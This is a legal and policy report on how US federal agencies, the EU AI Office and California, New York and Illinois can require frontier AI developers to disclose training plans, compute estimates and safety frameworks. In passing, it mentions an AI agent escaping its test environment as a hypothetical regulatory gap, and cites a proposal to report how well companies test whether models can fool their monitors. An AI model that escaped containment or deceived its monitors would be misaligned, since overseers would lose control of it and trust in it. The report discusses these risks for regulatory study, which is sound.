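Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned the use of the Defense Production Act. One objection was that the Act concerns production and Biden was using it to restrict AI. LawAI considered this objection legally weak. It is especially weak against the reporting requirement, because a company could train whatever it liked after reporting. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software would need these models, so the government had to know how many American companies could build them and whether it should encourage more to do so.

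That argument is strongest for training plans and computing clusters. Officials surveying shipyards would naturally ask how much capacity each yard expects to add, and a question about planned training runs is similar. The argument is harder to make for safety tests. The bureau said officials needed the results to decide on investments in protection, because unreliable models could cause accidents in defense equipment and enemies might use dangerous ones. But when it announced the rule, it stressed standards of safety and reliability and limits on misuse (Bureau of Industry and Security). A company could have quoted that announcement as evidence that the survey was really safety regulation. A judge might then have enforced the demand for plans while narrowing the demand for test results.

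LawAI took more seriously the objection that the draft imposed a new kind of duty, to report indefinitely. Earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at one time, and the bureau had last assessed the AI industry in 1994. The bureau replied that it needed an ongoing assessment to have accurate information for its decisions. The statute supports the bureau on this point, because the power to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" by regulation fits a repeated duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. Courts had also accepted continuing reports in *Morton Salt*, though from companies already under an order. The draft's open-ended list of questions was weaker, because section 705 requires officials to define the scope of an inquiry before they begin it.

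LawAI also recalled that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush criticized the use of section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime, saying it would intrude inappropriately on Americans who own and work in businesses. In 2003, Congress added a sentence to section 705 confirming that the power covers studies of the industrial base, and it did not limit those studies to wartime.

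Some critics may have worried less about reporting than about what it could lead to. Belfield has described how notice of a planned run could develop into a required risk assessment and eventually into required government approval. Section 705 gives officials no power to approve or block a run. LawAI considered whether the government could use Title I of the Act, which covers the allocation of scarce materials, to reserve chips for developers that met its conditions, and called such a use unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

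No court ruled on any of these objections, so the Act's use for AI remains untested.

### Revocation, and what survives

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with many of Biden's other policies (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Three days later, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Commerce had proposed its rule (AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024)) but had not finalized it. The department abandoned the rule, and the quarterly notices never began.

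The rule remained legally possible after Biden's order was revoked. The draft also cited the Defense Production Act itself and a 2012 order that passes the president's powers under the Act to Commerce, and neither depends on Biden's order. The administration gave up the reports by choice, and a later administration could send a new survey without waiting for Congress, provided the Act is in force.

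That last condition has become less certain. Most of the Act's powers expired on September 30, 2025 (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* (2025)). A law in November moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025)), and another in December moved it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). In early September 2026, President Trump signed a temporary spending law that extended several expiring programs, including defense production (The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026)). Authority under that law ends by December 11, 2026 (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)).

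Section 705 might outlast a lapse in the Act, because its text gives the president the power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. However, Congress exempted four other sections from the expiry date and not this one, so a developer that received a demand during a lapse could reasonably argue that the power had expired with the rest.

The administration still uses the Defense Production Act. In October 2026 it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026)). In November the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had earlier sought information about training runs, announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense, as Newsroom America reported. *The Closing Window* (2026) has again called for mandatory reports,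 this time on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks.

### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

On January 25, 2024, the day before Commerce sent its survey, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information and internal documents about the large cloud companies' investments in AI developers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require special reports for a study even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The companies had 45 days to respond.

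The FTC asked for the partnership agreements and the companies' strategic reasons for making them. It also asked how the partnerships worked in practice, including their effect on decisions about new product releases, the investors' oversight rights, and the topics of regular meetings. It sought the companies' own analyses of competition, market share and possible growth as well. Some of these documents would have contained parts of a strategy or roadmap, but the FTC requested them because they were relevant to the partnerships. It did not specifically ask for the size or training date of a company's next model.

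FTC staff published their report on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump revoked Biden's order. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff described the investors' shares of equity and revenue, their rights to be consulted, and terms requiring developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the public learned how these deals worked without seeing any company's roadmap.

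The staff warned that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. Microsoft, Google and Amazon also build their own models, so a developer that objects to showing officials its compute plan may already have shared part of it with a competitor, though under a contract it chose to sign.

The FTC's power has two advantages over the one Commerce used. It does not expire, and the FTC can generally send identical questions to fewer than ten companies without the approval that federal law requires for larger surveys. There are few enough frontier developers that the FTC could question all of them within that limit. However, its questions would have to concern competition or consumer protection, and each set of answers would describe the companies' plans only as of the day they replied.

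## The EU rules on AI models, 2024 to 2026

The European Union legislated what the United States had tried to do by executive order. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, requires developers to tell the European Commission about their largest models, sometimes before those models exist. The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

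Extra duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Wherever they are based, providers (the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market) must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Commission's powers to compel answers and impose fines took effect a year later. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

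### When a company must give notice

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the systemic risk condition or "it becomes known that it will be met." The last phrase means the duty covers training intentions as well as finished models.

Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives the reason for early notice. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, it states that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. EU lawmakers wanted the AI Office to anticipate launches and companies to contact it early. They thought early notice especially important for open-source models, because compliance may be harder to secure after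 release.

The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it interprets the duty to notify. Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, they should keep checking their actual and expected compute use, and notify if the total will pass the threshold.

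The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company reached it. It need not include training dates, the location of the chips or the purpose of the model.

It is less clear when the two weeks begin. Suppose the company in the earlier example of the American draft rule approves its run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations on March 10, 2026, and starts training on August 4. If it "knows" on approval that the run will cross the threshold, it must notify by March 24, 19 weeks before training. If it makes its formal estimate only on August 3, it could claim to have until August 17. By then the run would have used about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

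The guidelines partly support the earlier date, because they call for notice once a provider can reasonably foresee that it will probably reach the threshold. But they set no date for the estimate, except that it should come before the run. The American draft would have required a notice by April 15. The EU could remove the doubt by naming the record that starts the notice period, which is also the lesson of Iran's dispute with the nuclear inspectors.

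The EU rules are clearer than the American draft about what computation counts toward the threshold. Providers add up the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic data, including examples they generate but don't train on. They therefore cannot stay below the threshold by treating pre-training and a long stage of reinforcement learning as separate runs. They can leave out safety tests, failed data experiments and exploratory research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently.

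The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore use 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold, so it has to keep monitoring.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. The notice should then include actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size, data and training techniques. This notice reveals far more than the basic one, but only companies seeking an exemption have to write it. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as grounds for exemption, and the duties continue to apply while it considers the request.

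If a company fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative and may fine the company. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Act protects trade secrets on that list, so the Commission could probably leave out a model that the company has not announced.

### The code of practice and its forecasts

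The Act describes the extra duties in general terms, so the Commission invited independent experts to write a more detailed code. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

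Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must adopt a safety framework. They must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of each update, within five business days of confirming it.

The framework must include a forecast. For each risk that signatories divide into tiers, they estimate when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model" beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. For instance, a developer might write that it expects to have a model able to give serious help with biological weapons between April and December 2027, most likely in the summer.

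Such an estimate is a small part of a roadmap. It covers the date on which a company will "have" a model, so it should include models used only in-house, but it does not cover the size of a training run or the chips involved. Companies also define their own tiers, and a company with a few broad tiers will rarely expect to reach the next one. The code also lets signatories take into account forecasts produced jointly with other providers. The AI Office would learn more about the industry than about the company's own plans from an estimate based mainly on those forecasts.

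The framework must also describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier, and explain whether governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to go ahead with a model. At least once every 12 months after a launch, signatories review whether the framework is still adequate, partly by considering how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. That review could be more informative about a company's plans than the framework. But the measure on notifying the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, so officials who want the review may have to ask for it.

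Before launching a model, signatories also send the AI Office a model report on its characteristics and how they assessed and reduced its risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report comes too late to help officials prepare for a training run.

In a recital in the code, signatories recognize that the AI Office will treat information about future developments and business activities as "subject to change". A developer that honestly revises a planned date therefore has some protection against a claim that it misled the office.

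Companies submit these documents through EU SEND, a platform meant to keep them confidential and show that they are authentic, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. This is safer than the email notices in the American draft.

Providers that do not sign the code must report what other measures they use to comply, for example by comparing those measures with the code's. The Commission warns that these providers may receive more requests for information, because officials will know less about what they are doing. Refusing to sign is therefore an unreliable way to keep plans from the AI Office.

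### What the Commission can request under Article 91

Article 91 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission demand that a model's provider hand over the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require it to draw up, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act.

Article 53 requires technical documentation of every general-purpose model, except some open-source ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation includes the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy used, and national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them. Article 55 requires records of tests and serious incidents for models with systemic risk. The word "necessary" in Article 91 applies only to additional information, so the Commission does not need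 to explain separately why it needs to see a document that Article 53 or 55 requires.

A valid request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request. The company's authorized representatives must supply the information. Lawyers may answer for the company, but it remains responsible for what they send.

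The Commission can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must give good reasons, and access to the information must be necessary and proportionate for its tasks, which include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Article 91 gives the panel no power to question a company directly.

Unlike the competition rules, Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect a breach. The Commission can request information just to check that a provider is complying, much as American agencies can under *Morton Salt*. EU judges would probably still apply their necessity test, and after *HeidelbergCement* a request with a vague purpose would be at risk of annulment. Article 91 covers information as well as documents, so the Commission can ask about a training plan that nobody has written down, which an American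 subpoena for records cannot reach. *Orkem* may still protect a company from questions that would make it admit a breach.

Article 91 contains no procedure for challenging a request. A company would probably argue, citing the Luxembourg tax cases, that it must be able to go to court without first refusing to answer and risking a fine.

### Evaluations, confidentiality and fines

If the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks across the EU, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.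 The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

This power is of limited use for learning about plans because there has to be a model to evaluate. However, before asking for access, the AI Office can hold a dialogue with the company about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. Officials could use this dialogue to ask which tests the company has scheduled for a model still in training.

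Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* mentions trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. The exceptions in EU trade secrets law apply, including the one for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities must also protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it as soon as they no longer need it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*.

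Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. An American developer might want to know whether a compute estimate it sent to the Commission could reach another government, and under which agreement.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for failing to answer a request or refusing access to a model, but the Commission's *Article 101* page lists the same 3% ceiling for those failures as for other breaches.

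Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, so an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong should not lead to a fine, but a company could be fined for carelessly sending figures that its own records contradicted.

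### Does the Act cover models that are not yet on the market?

A company could object to many of these duties by citing Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market (reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024). The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity.

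*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. In an analysis summarized in September 2026, the lawyer Stijn Huijts similarly argued that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or tests before launch. An incident during a controlled test, such as an AI agent escaping its test environment, could therefore fall outside the rules. Huijts found a related gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms but has limited effect on models that are not part of a platform's service.

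In its guidelines, the Commission takes the broader view that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks continuously from then on. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

The Commission has the better argument on the duty to notify. A model normally passes 10^25 operations during training, so if the Act did not apply before launch, the words "will be met" in Article 52 would have almost no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law useless. Notifying the Commission also does not stop anyone from doing research.

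It is less certain that the duties to test a model and reduce its risks apply during training. The exemption in Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing and development, and the statements that these duties last for the whole lifecycle are in recitals, which cannot override an article. But Article 55 itself requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development. A judge could reconcile the two articles by applying the duties during development only to models that the company intends to launch in the EU.

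That would leave out models a company plans to keep for itself. Under the guidelines, companies should give notice if they train a model "with a view to placing it on the market", so a developer might say it has not decided whether to do so. The Commission does count internal deployment as placing a model on the market if the company uses the model in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used to decide which customers' accounts to close would probably qualify. A model used only to help design its successor is much less certain to qualify, although that use worries many safety researchers and is poorly covered by American law.

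A developer could also keep a very large model in-house and sell a smaller one trained on its output, a technique called distillation. The guidelines let the company exclude the larger model's training compute from its estimate for the smaller one, so the total might stay below 10^25 operations. But they also describe distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another, and they treat a provider's further development after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission could therefore argue that the two are one model, and the company would cite the rule on estimates in response.

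### Three requests to the same developer

Suppose a developer that already sells models in the EU has signed the code and told the Commission about its training run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The run is under way, and the company intends to launch the model in Europe. The Commission sends three requests under Article 91.

It first asks for the current compute estimate for that run and the assumptions behind it, including the number of chips and their utilization. The request is probably lawful because the Commission needs the information to check whether the notice was accurate and on time, and its guidelines already expect providers to document their assumptions. The company could cite Article 2(8), but that objection is weak where the Act requires notice during training.

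The Commission could probably ask the same question if the company had claimed to be below the threshold, because Article 91 covers providers of all general-purpose models. That solves much of Kwon and Casper's circular problem for companies already selling such models in the EU, but a company with nothing on the EU market could still deny that it is a provider. The Commission could not justify asking for a developer's whole compute plan in the same way, because much of the plan would cover exploratory research that does not count toward the threshold.

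The Commission can probably demand the safety plan for a developer's next model if the large pre-training run for that model has started. Under the Commission's reading of the rules, the developer must already assess and reduce the model's risks at that stage, and a schedule of tests and planned safeguards would help officials judge whether it is doing so. The developer could still object that Article 2(8) exempts the model until launch.

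If pre-training has not started, the request will probably fail, because under the Commission's guidelines the model's lifecycle has not begun and there is nothing to comply with yet. Officials would have to rely on the framework, which already describes the company's planned safety measures and the safeguards it would need at the next risk tier. They could also ask for whatever else they need to judge whether the framework is adequate for the models the company already sells. They may have to wait until training starts to learn which tests the developer has planned for a particular model.

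Finally, the Commission asks for the company's five-year product strategy. This request should fail because it does not concern a particular model and no article of the Act requires a company to have such a strategy. Most of the strategy would cover prices, customers and products irrelevant to compliance. The code's yearly review looks only 12 months ahead. Its risk tier forecasts have no fixed time limit, but they cover a single fact.

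The Commission could still get a few pages of the strategy. If the company used the strategy's forecasts to estimate when it would reach its next risk tier, officials could ask for those passages to check the estimate, which the code requires companies to justify. They could not rely on the Meta case to obtain the rest, because the searches in that case were part of an investigation into suspected breaches.

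### How the AI Office has used its position

The AI Office started work on these duties before it could enforce them. From August 2025 it received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the Office expects to continue or intensify them after August 2, 2026. The Office may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough.

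The office also encourages companies to cooperate informally while they are training a model. This lets officials ask about a model whose legal status is disputed, and lets a company show them a draft test schedule without arguing over whether Article 91 covers it. A phone call is also faster than a formal request, which matters when an unpublished roadmap changes every few weeks.

It also suits an office with few staff. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk was small, and cited a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left the August 2026 powers over general-purpose models in place. The firm finds it difficult to predict how the office will use those powers, and points out that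 the EU's data protection board and fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement.

Christoph would prefer the office to send early requests to every signatory, asking how it is meeting its commitments. That would make requests routine and expose gaps before companies got used to them. The example is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect. The Commission imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph thinks the proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously. If dialogues produce only vague assurances, AI developers may conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

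Dialogues are also a weaker source of evidence about plans. The company chooses what to show, and outsiders cannot see what officials asked or learned. Article 101 could be read to apply the fine for misleading information only to answers to formal requests. The office can reduce these problems by following an important conversation with a short written request that repeats the question.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report suspected breaches to the office. Since July 31, 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has explained how to do so. A complaint can give officials a specific subject to ask about, but these companies usually see a model only once it is available, so they are unlikely to know about a training run planned for next year.

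The AI Office's preference for dialogue also makes it less likely that a court will soon decide how far the Act covers models in training. A court could decide this only if the Commission took a formal step, such as sending a request or imposing a fine, and a developer challenged it. A request for the compute estimate of a run in progress would be a good test case for the Commission, because its legal position is strongest on that information.

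## State laws and the protection of trade secrets, 2025 to 2026

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, no federal duty to report AI training remained, and three states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. State officials will learn a good deal about how companies say they handle danger but much less about which models are coming, because none of the laws requires notice of a training run.

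### California

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Intended compute therefore counts only once training has begun. If the company in the earlier example had never trained a model above the threshold, SB 53 would cover it from August 4, when its run started, but not during the almost five months between approval and that date.

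SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively" in-house. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. Unlike the EU's code, SB 53 does not require a company to forecast when it will reach its next risk tier.

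SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, provided they describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law itself does not entitle officials to read it.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so a rival can't obtain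 one with a records request. A summary might mention an unreleased model that employees already use, but it would normally not include a model that exists only in a compute plan.

The Office has no power under SB 53 to demand the assessment behind a summary, or any other document. The state's attorney general has more options, because California's Government Code lets heads of state departments issue subpoenas in investigations within their authority. The California Supreme Court judged such subpoenas by roughly the *Morton Salt* test in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, by up to $1 million per violation, so the attorney general could investigate whether a company is following its framework. As in the earlier FTC example, a list of planned training runs would be relevant if the company had promised safety checks before training,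 and much harder to get if it had not, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Regulators may also learn about plans from employees. SB 53 protects employees who handle critical safety risks from retaliation if they tell the attorney general that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. But it is hard to show that a model poses a substantial danger before it is built.

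### New York and Illinois

New York first enacted a stronger law than the one now about to take effect. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough, and that on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that removed both requirements and brought the law close to California's. California's legislators had also dropped an audit requirement. A 2025 draft of SB 53 analyzed by the California State Assembly included annual audits from 2030, but the final law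 does not.

The amended RAISE Act creates a register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners, addresses and contacts. The state opened the filing portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). One contact must receive the state's inquiries, but the act doesn't expressly oblige the company to answer them. Large developers also file internal-use summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter under the guidance described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will help the state review the published frameworks.

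New York can also write further rules. Under section 1429 of the text published by the New York State Senate, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include "sharing plans and protocols", which probably means plans for sharing information about incidents, since the phrase follows a reference to that information. An official might instead read it as permission to make companies share their plans.

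The office could still try to require a short, confidential notice of planned runs, since the examples are not exhaustive and the act's definition of a developer already refers to intended compute. A company would reply that "consider" does not mean "impose" and that the legislature removed stronger disclosure duties when it amended the act. The company could also cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The notice would have a fair chance of surviving in court, but a demand for roadmaps would probably fail.

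Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries, so what is necessary depends on those rules. To check whether a company reviewed its safeguards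 before using a model extensively in-house, an auditor would need the review and the date the company decided on that use. If the framework ties safety tests to increases in training compute, the auditor could ask for the part of the compute plan that shows those increases. The auditor would rarely need a roadmap of products two years away.

State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes it with redactions and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks to see the report, it still gets a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might get one in other ways, such as through an investigation.

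The Illinois act leaves out the words "intends to use", so a company training its first very large model could argue that the act does not cover it until the run passes 10^26 operations. The state would answer that the act covers anyone who "initiates the training of" such a model. An established frontier developer could not argue this, because its earlier models already bring it under the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
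|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Notice of planned training | None | None | None |
| Register of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

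### Models that stay inside the company

Under all three laws, a developer publishes a report on a model when it makes the model available to others. If it keeps the model internal, officials depend on the quarterly summaries. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws, as they stood in January 2026, cover internal use but leave its limits vague. Neither law defines "extensively", and the later Illinois act uses the same word without a definition. A company may retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems every week, but the laws do not specify which changes require an update before the next summary. Officials also have to accept the summaries without verifying them, though Illinois's audits should partly fix that.

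*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what companies should report about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they deploy internally. The list includes how long a model works without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how well the company has tested whether the model can fool its monitors. It also includes what share of the computing power used to run models internally goes to models doing sensitive work, such as AI research.

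That last figure would be especially useful to a regulator interested in plans, since a sharp rise could mean that AI is taking over more of the research behind the next model. It is also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of compute and model families could reveal a new pre-training run to rivals well before release, and that news of a large shift toward internal use could push competitors to speed up. They suggest giving the details to auditors and regulators first, then publishing summaries or delayed versions. This would protect a company from its rivals but not from officials who dislike what they read. Their answer is that companies benefit from finding dangerous uses early, which is true of a company that would then stop those uses, but less so of one that fears losing its lead.

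*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's choice to let companies design their own safeguards and have government check them. It advises the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Each recommendation would help officials judge existing models. The third also gives them a reason to want developers' plans, because if models start designing their successors within a few months, a summary of last quarter's internal use could be out of date when it arrives.

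### When publication takes a trade secret

A state that required more than summaries would face constitutional objections, especially if it planned to publish what it received. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can count as property.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government can take property by disclosing a trade secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and the law let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court reasoned that a trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so disclosure destroys the property. Whether that was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted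 the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and breaking that promise would be a taking. There was no taking for data submitted earlier, when there was no such promise, or later, when Monsanto knew the agency could disclose it. The Court also held that Monsanto should seek compensation rather than an order stopping the program.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them. The companies already gave federal officials a confidential list that combined the ingredients without naming brands.

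A state might argue that a developer accepts disclosure by continuing to train models after a law takes effect, as Monsanto did by submitting data after 1978. That comparison is doubtful because Monsanto needed a permit to sell a hazardous product, and developers don't need one to train a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit that officials could grant in exchange for property.

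### When publication compels speech

Companies also argue that a duty to publish violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts are lenient toward rules that require a business to state plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to mention that losing clients could still owe court costs. It reasoned that the information was factual and uncontroversial and helped prevent deception. The Court refused to extend this leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), where California had required pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded abortions.

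In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied these limits to a technology company's reports. A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules on such content. The state would publish the reports. The court held that the law probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects, and that the state could have sought transparency in narrower ways. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

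An estimate of the compute used in a training run is a fact about the company's own work, so a law requiring the company to disclose it should be safe under these cases. A prediction that the next model will help people build biological weapons is closer to an opinion. A developer could cite *X Corp.* against a law requiring it to publish such a prediction, and the state would reply that a technical forecast is not a political judgment like deciding what counts as hate speech.

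### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, has raised both objections in an AI case. The law requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of the data they trained it on. Unlike SB 53, it has no general exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company said the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection and was too vague.

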